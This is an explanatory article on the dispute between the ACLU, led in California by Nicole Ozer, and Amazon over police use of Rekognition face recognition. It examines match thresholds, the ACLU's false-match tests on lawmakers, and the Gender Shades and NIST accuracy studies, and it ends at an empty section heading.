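# Nicole Ozer and the debate over facial recognition accuracy versus outright bans

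## What started the dispute between the ACLU and Amazon?

Face recognition software compares faces in images to judge whether they belong to the same person. Police in the United States commonly use it to identify unknown suspects by comparing a picture, such as one from a shop's security camera, with booking photos, which jails take after an arrest. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organization, published records showing that Amazon was supplying its face recognition service, Rekognition, to the sheriff of Washington County, Oregon, and the city of Orlando, Florida. The ACLU objected to the surveillance this made possible, an objection that would apply even if the software made no errors. It wanted Amazon to stop supplying governments, and Amazon refused. That July the ACLU ran a test in which Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with other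 people's arrest photos, and much of the public dispute since then has been about error rates.

Nicole Ozer, a lawyer, was the complaint's leading voice in California. She was the founding director of the Technology and Civil Liberties Program at the ACLU of Northern California, where she worked from 2004 to 2025. Her earlier work had mostly concerned who can authorize surveillance. According to EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group), she spearheaded a California law that requires the government to get a warrant before obtaining people's electronic information. She also created a model law for local democratic oversight of surveillance systems, which inspired 25 laws covering more than 17 million people. After the ACLU, she launched the Center for Constitutional Democracy at UC Law San Francisco, and she has been EFF's executive director since June 2026. EFF's biography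 of her, *Nicole Ozer*, credits her with helping to build and lead a global coalition against face surveillance, the ACLU's term for government use of face recognition to identify or track people. EFF also opposed face surveillance before she arrived. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restated its view that the technology is too dangerous for police whether or not it is fully accurate.

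Amazon's replies came mainly from Matt Wood, then general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing business that sells Rekognition. Wood has a doctorate in machine learning and spent almost 15 years at the company before leaving for the consultancy PwC. He returned in May 2026 as chief AI and technology officer, according to AWS's *Dr. Matt Wood*. In December he gave the final keynote at the company's annual conference, speaking about developers and ambition (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AI is expanding ambition, says AWS tech chief*).

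### How a police face search works

The software first turns the face in the officer's picture into a list of numbers called a "face vector". Two photos of the same person tend to produce more similar vectors than photos of different people. The agency has already processed its booking photos the same way, so the program can compare the new vector with each stored one and score each pair. This is a one-to-many search, whereas unlocking a phone is a one-to-one comparison between a face and the owner's. In its service terms, AWS describes the result as a prediction of the likelihood that the same person appears in both images, and warns that the feature "does not provide definitive identifications of any person."

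The matches the officer then sees depend on settings such as the confidence threshold, which is the lowest score at which the system reports a match. The agency, not the vendor, chooses this threshold.

In a hypothetical example, a detective searches a blurred picture of a man whose booking photo is in the database. His own photo scores 94, and photos of two strangers score 88 and 82. A threshold of 80 returns all three, two of them false matches. A threshold of 90 returns only the right man, and a threshold of 99 returns no one, which is a missed match. The detective then searches the face of a woman the county has never booked, and the nearest stranger scores 91. Thresholds of 80 and 90 both return a false match, while 99 correctly returns no one. A higher threshold therefore means fewer false matches but more missed ones. None of the three settings gets both searches right, and the detective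 cannot know beforehand whether the person is in the database.

A score of 94 also does not mean a 94 percent chance that the match is right. *About-Face*, an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, says that a score is useful only in comparison with other results from the same system. The chance that a reported match is correct also depends on whether the wanted person is in the database and how many strangers are in it. If one pair of strangers in 100,000 scored above the threshold, a search of 300,000 photos would return three strangers on average.

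Many systems return a ranked list of possible matches, called a candidate list. If the agency sets a threshold, a poor search returns a short or empty list. Without one, the system fills the list however weak the scores are. Washington County used a five-place list with no threshold, according to POGO. In the invented search for the woman, all five names would be wrong. POGO compares this with police lineups, where good practice is to tell witnesses that the culprit may not be present, so they don't feel pressured to choose whoever looks closest. A list that always has five faces carries no such warning. Live camera systems tend instead to check each passing face against a watchlist and alert an officer to one match, which leaves less time to reconsider.

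Amazon also sells facial analysis under the Rekognition brand. This function estimates traits such as gender or age without identifying the person. Wood (2019), in *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*, insisted that facial analysis and facial recognition are separate tools, and POGO also treats them as distinct. This matters to the dispute because the best-known outside study of bias in Rekognition measured how well it classified faces, while police searches depend on how well it matches them.

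### What the May 2018 records contained

ACLU affiliates in California, Oregon and Florida obtained the records through public records requests during a six-month investigation. Ozer and her colleague Matt Cagle described the findings in the ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology*. Washington County and Orlando had both become customers in 2017. The county had loaded at least 300,000 booking photos and built a mobile app that let deputies submit an image and scan for a match. Citing an email the ACLU had obtained, Johnson (2018) reported in *Amazon urged not to sell facial recognition tool to police* that the system cost $400 to load 305,000 photos, then $6 a month. Within about a year, deputies were using it about 20 times a day.

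Besides renting out the software, Amazon's staff offered the county troubleshooting and advice on "best practices", and promised Orlando free consulting to build a trial system. The county signed a non-disclosure agreement to see Amazon's plans for the product, and later cited that agreement when it withheld documents from the ACLU. Cagle and Ozer asked the county and Orlando for records of any public discussion before the purchase and for rules on use, and neither identified any. The sheriff's office did adopt a policy in April 2018, well after deputies had begun running searches. Its spokesman told Johnson that the county was not collecting faces en masse or putting cameras on street corners.

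Accounts of the Orlando program conflict. The ACLU, relying on Amazon, wrote that face surveillance was already operating across the city in real time. Ranju Das, who led Rekognition, had said in a public presentation that Amazon would search feeds from the city's cameras against photos of wanted people and alert the police to any match. The police department told Johnson that the trial involved eight city-owned cameras and a handful of officers who had volunteered their own pictures, and that the system was not used in investigations or public spaces. The police account is more specific. If it is right, the ACLU overstated what was running in May 2018, though not what Amazon and the city were trying to build. Detrick (2018) reported in *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition* that the city let the contract lapse the next month. By the time POGO wrote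 about it, the city was running a pilot again.

The ACLU of Northern California published Ozer's comment with the emails in *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*. "Rekognition marketing materials read like a user manual for authoritarian surveillance," she said. She argued that once a government had used such a system against the public, the harm could not be undone, and that the time to stop it was before anyone used it to track protesters, target immigrants or spy on whole neighborhoods.

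In a letter to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, which the ACLU of Northern California (2018) published the same day, a coalition asked the company to "take Rekognition off the table for governments." The signatories accepted Amazon's advertising, including its claims that Rekognition could search tens of millions of faces in real time and pick people out of crowds, and objected to the power this would give police and immigration authorities. The letter contains no complaint about error rates, though Malkia Cyril of the Center for Media Justice, one of the groups that signed, raised racial bias in the algorithms in that day's press release.

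Wood responded soon afterwards in AWS's *Some quick thoughts on the public discussion regarding facial recognition*. He wrote that there had been "no reported law enforcement abuse" of Rekognition, and that Amazon's acceptable use policy already barred customers from breaking the law or violating anyone's rights. Customers who did so could lose the service. He thought it wrong to ban a promising technology because bad actors might misuse it one day; by that reasoning, people might have been stopped from buying computers. The lack of reported abuse is weaker evidence than it sounds, because police had been using the product for only a year or so, and one of the two known customers had withheld documents under an agreement that Amazon drafted. The comparison with computers also addresses a broader demand than the coalition made. Its letter asked Amazon to refuse only customers with the power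 to arrest people, not to withdraw Rekognition from everyone.

### Amazon's moratorium and how far it reaches

Amazon changed its policy on June 10, 2020, during the nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis. In a two-paragraph announcement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, the company said it would halt police use for a year, which it hoped might give Congress time to pass rules. It would continue serving groups that look for trafficking victims and missing children.

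Ozer responded in a statement from the ACLU (2020) that she was glad Amazon was "finally recognizing the dangers" to Black and Brown communities, and noted that it had taken two years. But she said the threat to civil rights would not disappear in one year, and asked for a blanket moratorium on law enforcement use "until the dangers can be fully addressed." She also wanted the company to press Congress and state legislatures for the same moratorium, and to stop selling surveillance systems such as its Ring cameras.

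In May 2021 Amazon extended the halt until further notice without giving a reason, according to the Associated Press report in WHDH's *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition*. The moratorium was still in the service terms that AWS last updated on May 11, 2026, but it is narrower than the 2020 announcement suggested. The terms bar "police departments" from using the face comparison feature "in connection with criminal investigations", and they exempt searches for missing persons. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that archived copies of the terms include the limit to criminal investigations from June 26, 2020, about two weeks after the announcement. A copy from June 24 did not mention a moratorium.

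The same terms contain separate rules for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must independently review the evidence before anyone acts on an identification that could affect civil liberties. The agency must publish a description of its use, and except in an emergency, it may not conduct sustained surveillance of a particular person without something like a court order. These rules would have little purpose if the moratorium already excluded every such agency, so AWS apparently expects to have some customers that are law enforcement agencies but not police departments.

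In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Amazon's Rekognition in a project to review lawfully acquired images for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". It is unknown whether this includes matching faces. The FBI declined to comment to Computer Weekly. Amazon said that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation and that it was false to suggest it had relaxed its moratorium on police use. Charles Forrest, a former employee, has directly accused Amazon in a British employment case of selling the service to UK police. Amazon denied any breach, and the documents from Forrest's side were unverified when they reached the trade publication behind Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

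The moratorium does not cover armies. In November 2026 the Guardian reported from leaked documents that Israel's military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for facial recognition and analysis of images of Palestinians, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. AWS said that it could not see its customers' workloads, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. That is hard to reconcile with Wood's assurance in 2018 that Amazon cuts off customers who break its rules, because a company that cannot see what customers do with its service must mostly learn of violations from others.

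Since April 30, 2026, AWS has not let new customers sign up for Rekognition's streaming video analysis, the kind of function Orlando was testing, and it has not explained why. Accounts that had used the feature in the previous 12 months keep their access. For everyone else, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes* suggests processing video frames as still images.

### Three demands that are easy to confuse

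Journalists and the campaigners themselves often treat three requests as one, though the requests differ in who has to act and how long the result would last.

The coalition's 2018 letter asked Amazon, a seller of facial recognition, to act. Amazon could grant the request immediately and on its own, as it partly did in 2020, and could reverse its decision the same way. Even if Amazon agreed, police could still buy from a competitor. Nathan Freed Wessler made this point in a statement from the ACLU (2021) when Amazon extended its halt, calling on the Biden administration and legislatures to end police use entirely, regardless of which company sold the technology.

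A moratorium imposed by Congress would bind public agencies whatever the vendor's policy, but it would last only until a set date or until some condition was met. The ACLU asked President Biden for a moratorium on federal use in 2021. Ozer's phrase from 2020, "until the dangers can be fully addressed", could mean until error rates fall or until there are strict rules. For someone who thinks the tracking itself is the danger, it could mean something close to never.

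Most of the campaign's legislative successes have been local bans, which have no built-in end. By May 2021, the ACLU could list 15 cities and towns, from San Francisco to Portland, Maine, and two states, Virginia and Vermont, that had prohibited law enforcement from using facial recognition.

In Congress, the distinction between a moratorium and a ban is unclear. In June 2020, a couple of weeks after Amazon's announcement, four members introduced a bill that Common Dreams (2021) said would "effectively ban" government use of facial recognition nationwide. Sponsors reintroduced the current version, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, on September 25, 2026. According to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026), the bill would prohibit federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and require states to enact matching bans to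 qualify for certain federal grants.

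## Did the ACLU's test reveal a faulty product or a wrong setting?

On July 26, 2018, two months after it published the records from Oregon and Florida, the ACLU of Northern California released the results of its own test of Rekognition. Jacob Snow, an attorney there, described the method in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (2018). The ACLU loaded 25,000 publicly available arrest photos into the service and searched them for the face of every sitting member of the House and Senate. It kept the confidence threshold at Amazon's default of 80 percent. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition incorrectly matched 28 of the 535 members with arrest photos of other people.

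Amazon did not dispute the count but said the ACLU had used the wrong setting for police work. On that narrow point the evidence mostly supports Amazon, because a higher threshold removes most or all false matches of this kind. But the setting was Amazon's default, and the one police agency that Amazon acknowledged as a customer used no minimum score.

### What the 28 false matches show

Rekognition falsely matched about 5 percent of Congress. Nearly 40 percent of the false matches were of people of color, who made up 20 percent of Congress. Six of the falsely matched members belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus, including the civil rights leader John Lewis.

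Snow did not give an error rate for each group, but both rates can be estimated from his figures. People of color made up 20 percent of the 535 members, or 107, and nearly 40 percent of the 28 false matches, or about 11. The software therefore falsely matched about 10 percent of members of color, compared with about 4 percent of the other members (17 of 428). If race had made no difference, 11 or more of the 28 would have been people of color in only one or two such tests out of 100. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though 11 people are too few to establish how large the gap really is.

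People of color made up 39 percent of the false matches in the ACLU's test of Rekognition. Some press coverage misreported this figure, including Gizmodo's *Amazon Accidentally Makes Rock-Solid Case for Not Giving Its Face Recognition Tech*, which gave it as the error rate for non-white members of Congress, compared with 5 percent for Congress as a whole. An error rate of 39 percent would have required about 42 false matches among members of color alone, and the test produced 28 in total.

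The test also measured only false matches. The ACLU had put no photos of the members in the database, so the right answer to every search was an empty list. A system that never reported a match would have scored perfectly, though it would have been useless to a detective.

### Wood's objections

Amazon first responded the same day, saying that an 80 percent confidence threshold was acceptable for photos of "hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that it guided police to set at least 95 percent, as Gizmodo later quoted it. The next day, in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, Matt Wood (2018) told customers to use at least 99 percent for law enforcement matches, and even then to treat a match as only one input among others. According to GeekWire, he called 80 percent "far too low" for identifying individuals and said that Amazon would expect false positives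 at that level.

The best support for Wood's claim about the threshold came from outside Amazon. In 2020 the technology review site Comparitech repeated the ACLU's test and published the results in *Amazon face recognition falsely matches 105 US and UK politicians*. Its researchers searched for 530 members of Congress in four different sets of 25,000 arrest photos. At a threshold of 80 percent, Rekognition falsely matched an average of 32 members, slightly more than in 2018. It also falsely matched 73 of 1,429 British politicians at that setting. At 95 percent and above, it falsely matched no one in either group. Amazon may have changed the software in those two years, so this does not prove that all 28 of the original errors would have disappeared at a higher threshold. The ACLU could have resolved this by publishing the scores of the 28 matches, which would have shown how many were above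 95 or 99.

Wood's own evidence was a rerun in which Amazon compared the members of Congress with a database of 850,000 faces at a 99 percent threshold. It got no false matches in what would have been about 455 million comparisons. That is a strong result, but Amazon had changed the database as well as the threshold, replacing arrest photos with a dataset common in academic research. The rerun therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the threshold alone.

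Wood also gave no rate of missed matches, which a police department would need to judge his advice. According to Gizmodo, a slide from the Washington County Sheriff's Office shows a correct identification that scored 96.03, so a 99 percent threshold would have hidden it.

Wood also objected that the arrest photos might have skewed the results because they were not "appropriately representative". This could well have happened. A search looks for the faces most like the one in the picture, so a person will usually have more lookalikes in a database with more people of the same race, sex and age. If Black and Latino people made up a large share of the ACLU's arrest photos, Black and Latino members of Congress could have had more false matches even if the software handled all faces equally well. The ACLU's test alone therefore can't establish that Rekognition is less accurate on darker skin.

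However, the objection fails as a defense of selling the service to police, because police search arrest photos. Gizmodo pointed out that American police arrest darker-skinned people disproportionately, so the same skew would appear in nearly any search of a criminal database. Raising the threshold may not remove the skew. Comparitech found that Rekognition falsely matched 12 American and British politicians at scores of 90 or more. Six of them were not white, although non-white people made up about a fifth of Congress and a tenth of Parliament. The sample is very small, but it gives no sign that the racial disparity disappears as errors become rarer.

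Wood was right that the ACLU had not published its data. The ACLU named all 28 members and said an independent expert had verified the results, but outsiders could not repeat its searches, so Comparitech had to collect its own arrest photos.

### Snow's reply and the record of Amazon's advice

In the ACLU's statement of July 26, Snow answered the threshold argument by saying that Amazon had chosen the threshold. He said Amazon gave every customer the same 80 percent default and made no effort to ask what they were using Rekognition for. Amazon's website also showed an 80 percent score as an example of "Face-Based User Verification", which confirms a person's identity rather than recognizing objects such as hot dogs. A sheriff's office that kept the default settings would have had the same settings as the ACLU.

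He also returned to Ozer's objection from May, which would apply whatever the results at a 99 percent threshold. "Changing the matching threshold doesn't change the danger," he said, adding that it could make the danger worse, presumably because more reliable matching would make it easier to track protesters and immigrants.

The following day Snow mocked Amazon for moving the threshold from 80 to 95 to 99 percent within 48 hours. The ACLU (2018) attached a timeline with an entry for June 2017, when Amazon's cloud division published a guest post by Chris Adzima, the Washington County analyst who had built the sheriff's search tool. The ACLU said that Amazon and the county had written the post together and that the post set the threshold at 85 percent.

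*Using Amazon Rekognition to Identify Persons of Interest for Law Enforcement* (Adzima, 2017) includes code for two versions of the tool. The phone app's code sets the threshold at 0.85, but Rekognition's scores run from 0 to 100, according to the AWS guide to the service. Adzima probably meant 85 percent, but as written, his code accepts almost any face. The web version's code sets no threshold. Amazon published these instructions for police, which came nowhere close to requiring 99 percent, 13 months before Wood wrote that the company would "continue to recommend" that figure.

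### How Washington County used the tool

Adzima's post also describes a small trial. A detective sent analysts 20 pictures of people whose identities he knew but they did not. The analysts ran each picture through Rekognition and chose the face they thought matched best. They were right 75 percent of the time, and the remaining answers were wrong or missing even though a person made the final choice.

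One of the first real cases went better. A self-checkout camera at a hardware store took a clear picture of a man who left without paying. Rekognition returned four faces with scores above 80. One looked familiar to the staff, and a detective then found a Facebook photo of that man in the same hoodie. If the four faces belonged to four different men, three were false matches, and human review dealt with them as Wood said it should. With a 99 percent threshold, Rekognition might have returned no faces at all.

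Accounts of the county's cutoff vary. GCN (2017) reported that the tool returned up to five faces with a similarity above 50 percent. In early 2019 the sheriff's spokesperson told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*, a Washington Post story that ran in the Daily Herald, explained why, based on a visit to the county that March. Deputies wondered whether they had done something wrong when a search returned nothing, so Adzima made the system return five faces every time. He also removed the scores from the screen, so a deputy who wanted to follow Amazon's advice could not tell which results reached 99 percent.

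Amazon had said that the ACLU was misusing the product, but its staff defended the county. Wood wrote on Twitter that "every lead is reviewed and investigation is 100% human driven", and a company spokesman spoke approvingly of police who were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads", according to POGO. Amazon told Gizmodo that ignoring the 99 percent advice was not an irresponsible use of Rekognition, and it declined to say whether it tracked customers' thresholds. It then published guidelines that again called for 99 percent wherever a search could threaten civil liberties.

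The two positions are hard to reconcile. If police need a 99 percent threshold, Washington County was using the tool wrongly and Amazon should have objected. If human review is enough, the ACLU did not misuse the tool by setting it at 80 percent, which was stricter than the practice Amazon was defending. Amazon's documentation partly resolved the conflict, since it allowed lower thresholds where a larger set of candidates helps, as in searches for missing persons. But the county ran searches in cases from theft to homicide, according to Gizmodo's source in the sheriff's office.

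Wood's point about human review still deserves weight. The sheriff's policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a search result alone. Deputies and public defenders both said that, by the spring of 2019, nobody had challenged an arrest there on the ground that the match was mistaken. This is less reassuring than it seems, because deputies did not have to mention a search in their arrest reports, and defendants can't contest a search they never learn about. Officials spoke of dozens of arrests, but a records request turned up only nine case reports that mentioned facial recognition.

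Human review also catches some errors more easily than others. The county's training slides included a search for O.J. Simpson that returned a white man with a beard, a mistake any deputy would catch. The dangerous mistakes are matches to strangers who look like the suspect, and a face search is designed to find such people. Marc Brown, an Oregon public defender, told the Post reporters that a match could also lead officers to look for evidence that supports it instead of asking who committed the crime. Amazon added to its guidelines that officers should manually review all matches before detaining anyone, but only after the reporters sent questions.

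### The ACLU's second test

In August 2019 the ACLU repeated the experiment on the California legislature. It compared all 120 legislators with 25,000 arrest photos, and Rekognition falsely matched 26 legislators, according to ACLU of Northern California's *Facial Recognition Technology Falsely Identifies 26 California Legislators with Mugshots*. An independent expert from UC Berkeley verified the results. More than half of the 26 were lawmakers of color, but the ACLU did not report what share of the whole legislature lawmakers of color made up, so that figure alone doesn't show a disparity.

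Matt Cagle of the ACLU confirmed that the test again used the 80 percent default. Defense One's *Face-Recognition Tool Misidentified State Lawmakers as Criminals* (2019) quoted an Amazon spokeswoman as saying that the organization was "once again knowingly misusing and misrepresenting" the product. The charge had more force this time. In 2018 the ACLU could say that it had taken the product as Amazon supplied it. A year later it knew what Amazon would object to, and reporting the results at both 80 and 99 percent would have met the objection. The ACLU did have a good reason to include a low setting, because Washington County had by then confirmed that it used no threshold.

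The campaigners also drew different lessons from the result. Phil Ting, one of the 26, was sponsoring a bill to ban face recognition in police body cameras. He said that the software was "not ready for prime time", which leaves open the possibility that a better version would be acceptable. Cagle said that body cameras with face recognition would be a disaster for civil rights "regardless of the technology's accuracy".

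### From 25,000 photos to 300,000

Both tests used databases much smaller than Washington County's. The 2018 test compared 535 photos against 25,000 others, making about 13.4 million comparisons, and produced 28 false matches, or about 2 per million. At that rate and the same 80 percent setting, each search of the county's 300,000 photos would return about 0.6 false matches on average. If the errors were independent, nearly half of all searches would return at least one false match.

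This estimate assumes that the county's booking photos resemble the ACLU's arrest photos and that police pictures are as clear as official portraits, though many are not. It also assumes that each of the 28 members matched only one arrest photo. If some matched several, the true rate was higher. The California test used the same threshold and the same number of arrest photos but produced 26 false matches in 3 million comparisons. That is almost 9 per million, or about 2.6 per search of the county's database. The ACLU's published results do not explain why the rate for legislators in Sacramento was four times as high as the rate for members of Congress.

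Washington County's deputies saw more wrong faces than either estimate implies. Unless the database held several photos of the right person, at least four of the five candidates in each search were the wrong person. The county logged more than 1,000 searches in 2018, so deputies probably looked at over 4,000 wrong faces that year.

A stricter setting would have sharply cut the number of false matches, though perhaps not to zero. AWS cites a test by an outside laboratory, iBeta, which used high-quality images and a 95 percent threshold. In the demographic group with the worst result, Rekognition correctly rejected 99.99988 percent of pairs showing different people. That leaves 1.2 false matches per million pairs, or about one for every three searches of 300,000 photos. Comparitech found none at that threshold in 53 million comparisons with members of Congress. iBeta may have compared people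 only with others of the same sex and skin tone, who look more alike, but AWS does not explain how the laboratory paired them. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* still recommends a 99 percent threshold for police work.

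## What did Buolamwini, Gebru and NIST measure, and how were they cited?

The ACLU ran 535 searches in one test and 120 in the other, too few to settle whether Rekognition works worse on darker skin, so both sides turned to three other studies. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and elsewhere published two audits showing that commercial software often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. The later audit included Amazon's software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, then tested how well software recognizes faces, but did not test Amazon's. None of the three studies measured how often Rekognition returns the wrong person in a police search, or whether that happens more often to Black people.

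### The two audits of gender classification

Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told Congress that she began studying the subject after facial analysis software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of the faces in one US government test set and 86.2 percent in another common one, so a product could score well overall while doing badly on darker-skinned people.

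For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a more balanced set of faces from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face a skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face male or female. The table shows the share of each group that the software mislabeled.

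| System | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this on the South African portraits alone, where the photos were consistent and the skin types varied. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women there and made no other errors. They cautioned that skin type itself might not be the cause, because darker skin might go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the companies' training data.

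In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018. Deborah Raji, then an engineering student, carried out the audit as a summer intern at the Media Lab, according to Do (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's product mislabeled 8.66 percent of all faces and 31.37 percent of darker women. The figures for Kairos, a smaller vendor, were 6.60 and 22.50 percent.

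By those rates, Amazon's software got about 110 of the 1,270 faces wrong, and about 85 of those were darker-skinned women. Its error rate for everyone else was about 2.5 percent. Amazon was about as accurate as IBM and Face++ had been the year before. Public embarrassment may have made the other companies improve, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so there is no way to know how much those two had improved without it.

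Both audits are good evidence that these products misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of other people, even in clear portraits. They are only indirect evidence about police searches. Buolamwini and Gebru left identification to future work. Buolamwini went further in her testimony, noting that error rates reached 47 percent for some dark-skinned women, barely better than a coin toss, and that software searching among thousands or millions of people faces "much larger odds". The comparison is intuitive but weak, because a program could mistake a woman for a man in two photos and still correctly match the photos to each other.

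### Wood's objections and the researchers' replies

In January 2019, the day after the second audit came out, Matt Wood wrote that facial analysis and facial recognition were "completely different", both in how they work and in the data that Amazon trained them on. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, agreed in its *Note to Press* (2019), but blamed journalists for confusing the two. ITIF wrote that the study made "virtually no mention of facial recognition". Wood, however, quoted the paper as setting out to expose weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products". If that quotation is accurate, the researchers had helped to create the confusion.

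In the spring, 26 AI researchers answered Wood in an open letter and called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. They argued that many specialists regard facial recognition as one type of facial analysis, and that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other". This is a sound reason to test the matching software, but it doesn't show what the test would find.

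Wood also objected that the audit had used an outdated version, which Amazon had significantly improved in November 2018. The August figures do not describe the later product, and readers of the January headlines could easily have missed that. Buolamwini replied that customers sometimes keep using older versions and asked how many had moved to the new one, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

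He next complained that the researchers had not disclosed their confidence threshold. Gender software can return a confidence score with each label, and Amazon advised customers to ignore labels below 99 percent where a mistake could hurt someone. ITIF argued that counting every label, however uncertain, had exaggerated the problem. It cited IBM's own replication, which found an error rate of 3.46 percent, against 16.97 percent "in the initial study". That comparison was wrong, because *Gender Shades* put IBM's error rate at 34.7 percent for darker women and 12.1 percent overall. The 16.97 percent figure fits the August 2018 retest, done after IBM had released new software.

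Buolamwini replied that software can be confident and wrong, and that many users never change the default settings. In *Gender Shades*, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker women. These scores suggest another difficulty, which is that a strict threshold would have reduced the number of darker women IBM's software mislabeled partly by leaving many of them without an answer.

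Wood then cited two tests that Amazon had run itself. In the first, the company ran its updated gender software on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found "no significant difference in accuracy" between the groups. Wood gave no error rates. The letter's signatories objected that ethnicity is a poor substitute for skin type, since people of the same ethnicity can have very different skin types.

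The other test did address the right task. Amazon searched for faces from parliamentary websites in MegaFace, a research collection of one million images, and got no false matches at a 99 percent threshold. The test was much like Amazon's 2018 rerun of the ACLU's test, and Wood again gave no rate of missed matches. The result also depends on the demographics of the collection. NIST later cited a Homeland Security study in which strangers of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false matches as strangers paired at random. If MegaFace contained few Black faces, Black politicians had few potential lookalikes in it. Buolamwini complained that Amazon had not published the demographics of its test data, so outsiders could not check.

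ITIF and Buolamwini also disagreed about whether police use gender classification. ITIF said that police do not use it on the people they encounter. Buolamwini replied that officers can use such labels to narrow a search. In her testimony, she cited an Intercept report that IBM had given New York police tools to search video by hair color, skin tone and facial hair. The report shows police interest in this kind of software, but it is not evidence that Amazon's police customers used the feature Raji had audited.

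### What NIST found about matching faces

In December 2019, NIST published by far the largest of the three studies, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). The researchers ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from American arrests, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Only the arrest photos had race labels, so the researchers used country of birth for the others.

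NIST agreed with Wood that the two gender-classification studies "did not evaluate face recognition algorithms", although people had widely cited the results against such algorithms. But NIST's own results gave critics better evidence than those studies had. False-match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3.

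In one-to-one comparisons of application photos, false matches were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. In American arrest photos, the false match rate was highest for American Indians and also elevated for Black and Asian people. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men.

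Missed matches, by contrast, were least common for Black people in the arrest photos, though the researchers warned that this might reflect the time between the two photos rather than race. In the lower-quality photos from border crossings, missed matches were more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. So the claim that face recognition is "less accurate" for Black people can be true or false of the same algorithm, depending on the type of error and the quality of the photos.

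The algorithms differed most in one-to-many searches, the kind police mostly run. The racial gaps found in one-to-one comparison usually carried over to these searches. At the same threshold, searches for Black women commonly returned a false match about ten times as often as searches for Black men. But large gaps are avoidable. Grother and colleagues could detect no such differences in false matches for some algorithms, including ones from Idemia, NEC, Aware and Toshiba. The NEC algorithm was also, on many measures, the most accurate they had evaluated.

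The report also contains a formula for how strict a search has to be:

false-match rate per comparison = share of searches that return a false match ÷ number of people in the database

If a sheriff with 300,000 people on file will accept a false match in one of every 100 searches for people who are not in the database, the software can wrongly match no more than about one pair of strangers in 30 million. Raising the match threshold achieves this but also causes more missed matches. When the researchers made one algorithm strict enough to give a false match in only one of 10,000 searches for people outside the database, it missed half of the people who were in it. They attributed this partly to twins and siblings, who look alike to the software at almost any threshold.

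These false-match rates mean little where the police use no threshold and the system always returns a fixed number of faces. Grother and colleagues called demographic differences in the algorithm's false matches "immaterial" in that case, because the outcome depends on how well the person reviewing the list rejects the wrong faces. Washington County's system works this way, returning five faces per search. Chris Adzima, who built the county's tool, defended it by saying that a human makes the final decision, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). But the NIST report, which did not itself test human reviewers, cited earlier studies in which they performed poorly or unevenly, and in which the race and sex of both the reviewer and the person in the photo affected the result.

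### Amazon's absence from the federal tests

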